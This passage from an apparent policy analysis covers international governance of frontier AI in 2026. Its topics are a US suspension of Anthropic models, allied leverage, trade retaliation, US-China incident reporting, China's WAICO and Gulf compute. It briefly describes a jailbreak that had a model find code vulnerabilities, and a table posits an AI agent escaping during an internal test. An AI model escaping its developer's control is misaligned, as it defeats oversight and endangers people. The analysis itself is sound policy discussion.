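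The ban soon affected Americans too, because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Separating users by nationality would have been very difficult. Other companies build Anthropic's models into their own software, so a request sent from an American firm's computer may come from a Canadian employee or a program that serves customers in Spain. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, which was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models for such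 flaws would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

The government may have had evidence it did not share, and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Either way, the process was poor, because the company got no detailed reasons and no chance to fix the flaw first. Anthropic said it would support a law that let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair procedure.

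Washington lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

The episode also shows that the Trump administration is willing to restrict frontier models itself, since it took one off the market within days of its release, but objects to other governments having a say.

### What the allies learned from it

The ban came three days before the G7 summit at Évian. Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS expected it to be a "key topic" there, according to Fortune (2026). An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) thought the ban would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific.

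Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised how dangerous such models could be but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products could be switched off like a light. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported that he asked the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

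Macron's warning about value is sound, because the ban works against another American policy. As Scott described, Washington promotes what it calls the American AI technology stack, in which other countries buy American chips, cloud services and models, often with American public financing. A foreign hospital or bank is less likely to build its systems on a product that could suddenly become unavailable.

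Some European companies blamed Trump, but Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian developer Domyn, said the administration had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic advertised its models' ability to find software flaws, according to The National (2026). Domyn stands to gain customers from doubts about American suppliers, so he had less reason than most to be upset.

The ban supports two opposite policies. If one government can switch off a model that many countries use, those countries have good reason to develop alternatives together and agree in writing on when a cut-off is justified. A common rule could, for example, require a government to notify its allies, give written reasons, and let hospitals and power companies keep access for a period. Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board said in August that safe and responsible release "on a global basis" should be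 a priority, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

But a country that depends on American models also has a reason not to annoy the American government. If a hostile state's hackers have an advanced model and a British or Australian power company doesn't, that is a security problem. A minister who expects to need a favour next month may decide not to support a fine on an American developer, and the "trusted partners" scheme would increase this pressure.

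Cooperating with the Americans did not protect allies' access either. The British AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for British users. This weakens the case for a government to give up its own rules in return for access, because it could still lose the model.

The damage was small because the ban was short and older models kept working. A longer ban would do more harm, and that potential harm grows each year as companies hand more work to AI agents they can't quickly replace.

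### Trade retaliation

Canada has the most to lose from a trade dispute, because more than two-thirds of its goods exports go to the United States. It has already dropped one digital policy under pressure. On 27 June 2025, days before large technology companies' first payments of Canada's digital services tax were due, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada. Two days later, Canada announced that it would scrap the tax, and the talks resumed. Trump broke them off again that October over an Ontario government advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan criticizing tariffs.

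A rough calculation shows why Canada gave way over its digital services tax. Its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. Canada exports more than C$500 billion of goods to the United States annually, so each extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would cost Canadian exporters and American buyers more than C$5 billion a year between them. A frontier AI law would raise hardly any money to offset such a loss. Its benefit would be a lower risk of accidents, which no finance ministry can reliably value in dollars.

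Vass Bednar, director of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, said Canada had been shy about confronting the technology giants for fear of retaliation or of damaging trade negotiations. *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2025) also quotes Evan Solomon, the AI minister, as saying that "Canada can't regulate alone" while the United States and China reject new rules. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Australia decided to regulate by itself, but Australia risks less than Canada because it sends only a small share of its exports to the United States.

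Other allies have had similar experiences. In August 2025, Trump threatened additional tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. That December, after the EU fined the social network X, the American trade representative's office named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions in return. That month, the United States also paused a technology agreement with the United Kingdom that covered AI, partly because of disagreements over other trade matters.

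If the allies acted together, retaliation would cost the Americans more. In 2024 the United States imported about $68 billion of goods from the United Kingdom, 2% of its total goods imports, so a tariff on these alone would barely affect American prices. The EU, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom together supplied about $1.2 trillion, or more than a third of the total. Tariffs on all of these goods would raise prices enough that American voters would probably notice.

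The members' size is not enough if they are unwilling to use it. In July 2025 the EU, the largest of these exporters, accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States rather than fight a trade war. German carmakers and Irish drug companies, which sell a lot there, will probably always want a quicker settlement than Finland's AI experts. An agreement could help by committing members in advance to respond to retaliation against any of them, but nobody has proposed this for AI.

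### Britain and Japan

The United Kingdom signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) reports that when the UK declined to sign the summit's declaration in February 2025, a British minister denied that his government was siding with the Americans, and a spokesperson mentioned concerns about national security and "global governance".

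The same concerns may explain why Britain did not sign the 2026 Call for Control, which asks states to explore a new international institution, but access to models is a more likely reason. The call came out in September, the same month the Americans asked developers to withhold models from the British institute. Signing a text that Trump was about to denounce could have made that access harder to recover.

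This choice has some merit for Britain, because its institute finds real flaws in models and signing a voluntary declaration would not have improved any of them. But the other allies lose the country with the most testing experience, and refusing to sign anything Washington dislikes may not extend Britain's access by much.

Japan's reluctance seems to be mostly about how to oversee AI models. After the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more international exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to oversight, according to Libnanews (2026). Before joining a binding agreement, Japan would have to give a regulator powers that its parliament chose to leave out of its 2025 AI law.

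Japan's foreign ministry has also published a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose signatories want an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. The American-led *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to computing. These texts suggest that the United States will join agreements with its allies on growth and supply. Adding a safety clause to one of them might be easier than negotiating a separate treaty. For example, the partners could require good security at any data centre that uses the chips they supply, which would also protect American technology.

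### Everyone wants an AI industry

Canada and several European countries want both to regulate frontier AI and to have companies that build it. Ursula von der Leyen, presenting the European Commission's plans for chips and cloud computing in June 2026, said "we can not afford to depend on others" for the technology that runs hospitals and power grids (Scott). Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told a conference in Montreal that his country's alliance with Canada was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China (CityNews).

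Canada's largest single AI investment is C$1.6 billion in Cohere. Carney said Canada would not wait for others, including people it does not trust, to decide the future of AI, according to Global News. The government had previously given Cohere C$240 million towards a C$725 million data centre. It has also committed C$705 million to a supercomputer and almost C$342 million to computing for researchers.

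These sums come to about C$2.9 billion, or roughly US$2 billion. Anthropic's reported computing commitments average about $1 billion a week, so the Canadian money would cover about two weeks. It won't give Canada an alternative to Mythos, but Cohere doesn't need to match Anthropic's spending, because its business and government customers often want a reliable system under their own control more than the most capable one.

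A domestic AI industry can make a country both more and less willing to accept binding rules. A country with a usable model of its own has less to fear if the United States cuts off access to American models, so it can accept stricter rules. But it also has a company that will object to new duties, as Mistral did during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The company's objections come immediately, while the protection against a cut-off may take years to develop.

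### The capture objection

On 16 September 2026 Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, spoke on the Montreal panel with Solomon and Wildberger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for developers to slow down together and for the American government to relax competition law so they could cooperate on safety. Gomez called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them" through regulatory capture.

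France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, agreed, saying on the same day that the calls to slow down came from those "at the top of the class", who wanted to stay in first place. His government was trying to set up a G7 testing group at the time and hosted the Paris Call two months later, so the French position seems to vary between ministers.

One reply is that Anthropic had asked for regulation for years, including when it was much further from first place. Another is that Yoshua Bengio gives similar warnings without selling a model, although his non-profit receives public money for a safer kind of AI. A third is that a rule can spare smaller companies, since duties that start at a high level of spending on computing would affect OpenAI long before most start-ups.

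The wording of the rules matters more than the large developers' motives, which may not be pure. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, would override some state safety laws, which is a good reason for legislators not to copy it, but a duty to report break-ins gives Anthropic no obvious advantage over Cohere.

Gomez's complaint about competition law is his best point. The law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to release products, because such agreements harm customers. If developers got an exemption, they could use safety meetings to divide up the market. Governments avoid this problem by setting the limits themselves, so his objection is an argument for binding public rules. He wants many interests involved in writing them. Cohere has also signed the EU's code of practice and the Paris Call, alongside the companies he criticised.

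Gomez also attacked people who put a number, such as 10%, on the risk of human extinction from AI. He is right that such numbers are personal guesses, since nobody can calculate the risk. But the events of mid-2026 are enough to justify incident reporting and secure test environments without such an estimate.

### What leverage do the others have?

Developers need the revenue from an allied market of roughly 700 million people outside the United States, so the threat to exclude them is powerful. But it is hard to carry out, because a government that banned a popular model would disrupt its own companies, much as the American order did in June. A smaller penalty would be more credible. Members could block a developer's next model but let customers keep the one they already have, just as American aviation ratings block new flights but let existing ones continue.

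The allies' leverage over chip-making equipment goes beyond ASML. The mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines come from Zeiss in Germany, and Tokyo Electron in Japan makes nearly all the machines used alongside ASML's to coat and develop silicon wafers. Withholding parts and servicing would work much faster than refusing to sell new machines, because the machines need constant maintenance, but it would first hurt TSMC in Taiwan, which has done nothing wrong. The United States also has leverage over ASML, whose light sources are made in San Diego. The allies could use their leverage to deter an extreme American step, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a requirement to report incidents.

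**Talent.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and much of the research behind today's models came from Toronto and Montreal. Many researchers at American developers are also foreign citizens. Governments can't order them to come home, but they can offer visas, jobs and computing power, and the June order gave these researchers a reason to consider such offers. Recruitment is slow, and it strengthens the allies' own developers without giving the allies control over American ones.

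Canada and Norway have cold weather and a lot of hydroelectric power, which AI companies want for their data centres. Canada has recently used this advantage, but not for AI safety. Global News reported that Solomon had announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies to limit noise and pollution from new data centres and to consult communities about water and electricity. He could have also asked them to report dangerous incidents at those sites, but if he had asked for too much, they could have built in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

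One adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa said that Canada lacked the bargaining chips, "the right chips right now", to call for a pause in AI development (BetaKit). That seems right for a pause, which would cost American developers a great deal. The leverage is probably enough for a modest duty, because a developer that refused a little paperwork would lose access to a large market.

The table shows roughly what the allies could enforce if they acted together without the United States.

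| Measure | Could they enforce it? | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents that harm people in member countries | yes, by fining developers that sell there | threaten tariffs |
| Safety reports as a condition of public contracts | yes | complain that the rule is discriminatory |
| Security and reporting rules for data centres on their soil | yes | refuse licences for the chips |
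| Tests before a model goes on sale in member countries | yes, if the developer hands over the model | forbid it to do so |
| Duties on a model used only inside an American company | only by threatening the company's sales | forbid it to hand over records |
| Stopping a release in the United States | no | – |
| Recalling an open-weight model | no | – |

The allies can enforce the first three measures under laws that national governments have or could easily pass. The fourth would give them less safety than it appears to, because a model they kept off their own markets could still endanger them from abroad.

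The first three measures would still have made a difference in 2026. For example, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach much sooner, though none of the three would have prevented it.

Someone would also have to organise the group, and Canada has been reluctant to claim that role. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots, and to the money for Bengio's research (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). France wants to lead, but its G7 presidency ends in December.

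### Who chairs the G7 and the G20 in 2027?

Under the G7's usual rotation, the United States takes over from France as chair on 1 January 2027. The chair chooses the subjects, runs the ministerial meetings and writes the first drafts of the statements. The United States does not seem to have announced an AI programme for its year. Given its record, it will probably favour AI adoption, exports of American technology and perhaps cyber defence. France's attempt to revive its testing group in December 2026 is therefore its last as chair, and the Americans can simply wait for France's term to end.

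The United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027, after the United States. Libnanews reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI high on the agenda and wants to advance international standards while promoting its use on problems such as cancer and dementia. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China or any other member can block a joint text. But the chair decides what officials study. Britain could ask the Financial Stability Board to report on how banks would cope if a government suddenly switched off a model they rely on. Washington's allies and China might well agree on that question.

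## Would an allied agreement work with China and other states outside it?

An allied agreement could set rules for anyone who sells AI in member countries, including Chinese companies. But it could not make a Chinese developer test a model it uses only in China or publishes for free, and it would not bind non-member states that host data centres.

| Situation | Would the allies' rules apply? |
|---|---|
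| A Chinese company sells access to its model in Germany | yes, as a condition of selling there |
| A Canadian cloud company hosts a Chinese open-weight model | to the cloud company, not the developer |
| A Chinese developer's agent escapes during an internal test | no, unless the company also sells in member countries and the rules cover the whole group |
| An American developer trains in Abu Dhabi and sells in Japan | yes, if the rules cover the whole group |
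| An Emirati developer trains a model only for its own government | no |

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for general ability, then counts how long Chinese developers took to match each American score.

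The British AI Security Institute has a narrower estimate, that open-weight models take four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking. Both open models it named are Chinese, so this is also a fairly recent estimate of China's lag in one dangerous skill.

Both estimates cover only released models, so they leave out models that developers on either side use only internally. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the trailing developers' models are. A developer can train its model to do well on well-known tests, or to copy an American model's answers, and this can improve its scores more than its performance on unfamiliar work.

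If the figures are roughly right, an allied rule that stopped a dangerous release would delay the danger by about half a year, unless Chinese developers also held back. That would give a power company enough time to install security updates but not to replace its old software.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Much of this review concerns political content, but it gives China a mandatory check before release, which the United States lacks. Adding tests for hacking or biological weapons to that check would be easier than creating a new one.

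### A small group or the whole world?

The usual argument for starting with a small group is that ten governments can agree faster than 193. Allies also trust one another with secrets, and once they have a working standard, others can join it.

The events of 2026 support the point about speed less than one would expect. The G7's seven members could not agree on France's testing group, while the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents five days after Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed one. Two rivals can apparently agree quickly on a narrow subject that worries them both.

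Which countries join matters more than how many. According to a UN scientific panel cited by Brookings, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. An agreement that included the United States would cover at least three-quarters of this computing power, even with only a handful of members. If the United States stayed out, Canada, Europe, Japan and the other allies would cover less than a tenth, though they could still use access to their customers as leverage.

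The proportions are very different by population. The G7, the EU and the Five Eyes together have a little over a billion people, about 13% of humanity. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later he welcomed the Call for Control, which began with 20 countries, so he doesn't seem to object to small groups that other countries can join.

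Many governments outside the group also want an agreement to help them build their own AI capacity. Before the UN's July meeting on AI, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reported that governments were the only group to rank such help first, while most other groups put safety first. An agreement that only imposes duties offers little to a country whose main worry is that it will have no AI industry.

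Chinese officials are likely to see an allied agreement as containment. Xi Jinping warned in July against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* read as a rebuke to Washington. American officials have given him reasons to suspect containment. Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the export controls are already reducing the allies' future leverage.

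Outsiders may also race harder if members slow down, which is a reason to avoid long delays but not incident reports or better security.

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus modeled a similar problem in climate agreements. Without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions did very little. With a small tariff on non-members' goods, a large group of countries found it worthwhile to join and cut emissions a lot. By this reasoning, the allies would need to penalize countries that stay outside, not just allow them to join. China can retaliate, however, and it threatened countermeasures within a day of new American chip restrictions in November, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

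### One group that grew and one that stayed closed

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year, seven exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on conditions for selling it, such as international inspections. They were Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

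The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a good precedent for starting small, but not for starting with allies only. It included the West's main rival, the Soviet Union, from the beginning, because the Soviet government didn't want more nuclear states either. It took almost 30 years to bring in China. Because the group decides by consensus, each new member gained a veto, which China has used to keep India out.

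The allies' other Cold War export group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), never admitted its rivals. From 1950 its Western members, later joined by Japan and Australia, restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom probably slowed Soviet computing, but some companies in member countries evaded its controls. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, and Russia was a founding member of the arrangement that replaced it.

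CoCom could deny the Soviet Union machines but could not get it to behave more safely, because nothing it did would have earned it membership. The American-led coalition that Dario Amodei described at Évian, which would exclude China from its chip trade, would have the same limitation. An agreement that sold chips to any country that accepted tests and inspections would work more like the nuclear group. The United States would probably reject it, because American chip controls are meant to preserve a lead as well as prevent accidents.

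AI is also harder to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because a supplier can refuse to ship a reactor but cannot withhold a model that is already free to download.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has the widest membership but the least power over developers. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel presented its first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where all 193 member states had a seat.

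The report warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That was probably wise, since China and the United States are more likely to accept a shared description of loss of control from a panel that isn't also telling them what to do about it.

The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion were pleased that poorer countries finally had a real say, while others found the debate abstract.

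In September the panel published a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported that Guterres invited experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, is the last that the General Assembly has so far authorised.

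### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington in September. They will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on the dialogue's name, and the American text calls the subject "super intelligence" while the Chinese one calls it AI. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical.

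Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one likely trigger, an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and probably hire technical staff. Companies in the United States have no federal duty to report such incidents. Until they do, the US government can warn China only about incidents that a company reports voluntarily or under a state law, or that American agencies discover themselves.

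China seems to want a more formal system. An account linked to China's state broadcaster, republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, described three topics for the next round of US-China AI talks: a common scale of risks, rules on incident reports, and a larger role for other countries. The rules would cover what to report, how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as saying his state could try out cooperation before the federal government did.

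Bessent described a more modest plan on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

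Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump also opposed global AI regulation at the regional summit there. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Press accounts do not make clear whether it took place.

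Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that September's results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He may be too pessimistic about incident reports, which don't reduce either side's lead, but he is probably right about limits on what developers may build.

US allies can also hold their own talks with China. In November, Australia and China agreed to hold a separate dialogue on AI safety, governance and use, UDN reported. If Australia passes its planned law on incident reports, it will meet Triolo's first condition before the United States does.

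### China's own organisation

Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Members are to share technology, align their national strategies and run joint research and training, according to Клерк.ру's Russian article *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, but none of this requires developers to test their AI systems.

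Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) at the end of July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that by early November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. WAICO has since held its first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times.

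No G7 or EU country was among the 29. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States seems very unlikely to accept, but the invitation lets Beijing present its group as the open one.

WAICO appeals to governments without an AI industry because it promises technology and training, while the allies mostly promise caution in their texts. The allies could compete by offering outsiders computing time, help with testing and places for their staff in AI safety institutes. Accepting these offers would not require a country to change sides. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the Chinese agreement in July and the Call for Control in September, and also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

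### The Gulf states as a test

The Gulf is the best test of whether the allies can bring in states that might become havens from the agreement's rules. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed the Call for Control alongside Canada, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not among its first signatories.

The computing there is already significant. G42 and Humain, the two Gulf companies with American chip licences, may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Such a chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that:

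35,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second = 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

Either company could therefore reach California's threshold in about a month, and the EU's in a little over three days, if it used all its chips for one model.

Some evidence suggests that Gulf companies will accept strict conditions in return for technology. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The chip licences of 2025 also carried security and reporting conditions. These conditions are mainly meant to keep technology from China, but a licence could also require the operator to report large training runs and admit outside testers.

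The US government would have to want this, and its latest rule suggests that it doesn't. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics. The rule would therefore not stop an American developer from training in Malaysia to avoid safety rules at home.

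The other allies can offer customers to the Gulf states. Abu Dhabi is building far more computing capacity than the Emirates need, so it has to rent much of it to foreigners. If European and Canadian regulators accepted that an Emirati data centre met their standards, European and Canadian banks and hospitals could use it more easily, and its owner could charge more. The Emirates might then accept some paperwork and a few inspections in return for membership.

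Supervising G42 would be awkward because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. A local regulator would be checking a company run by one of the country's most powerful men. The allies would need access for their own inspectors, or at least reports sent directly to an office abroad. Abu Dhabi also funds Falcon, a family of open-weight models, and might resist any requirement to test models before publishing them.

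Canada or Norway, which signed the same text, could sensibly start by asking the Emirates to report any training run above 10^25 FLOP in their territory. The report would include the customer's name and the amount of compute but nothing about the model. The Emirates could agree to this without slowing anyone down. If they refused even this small request, their signature under a call for mandatory testing would mean very little.
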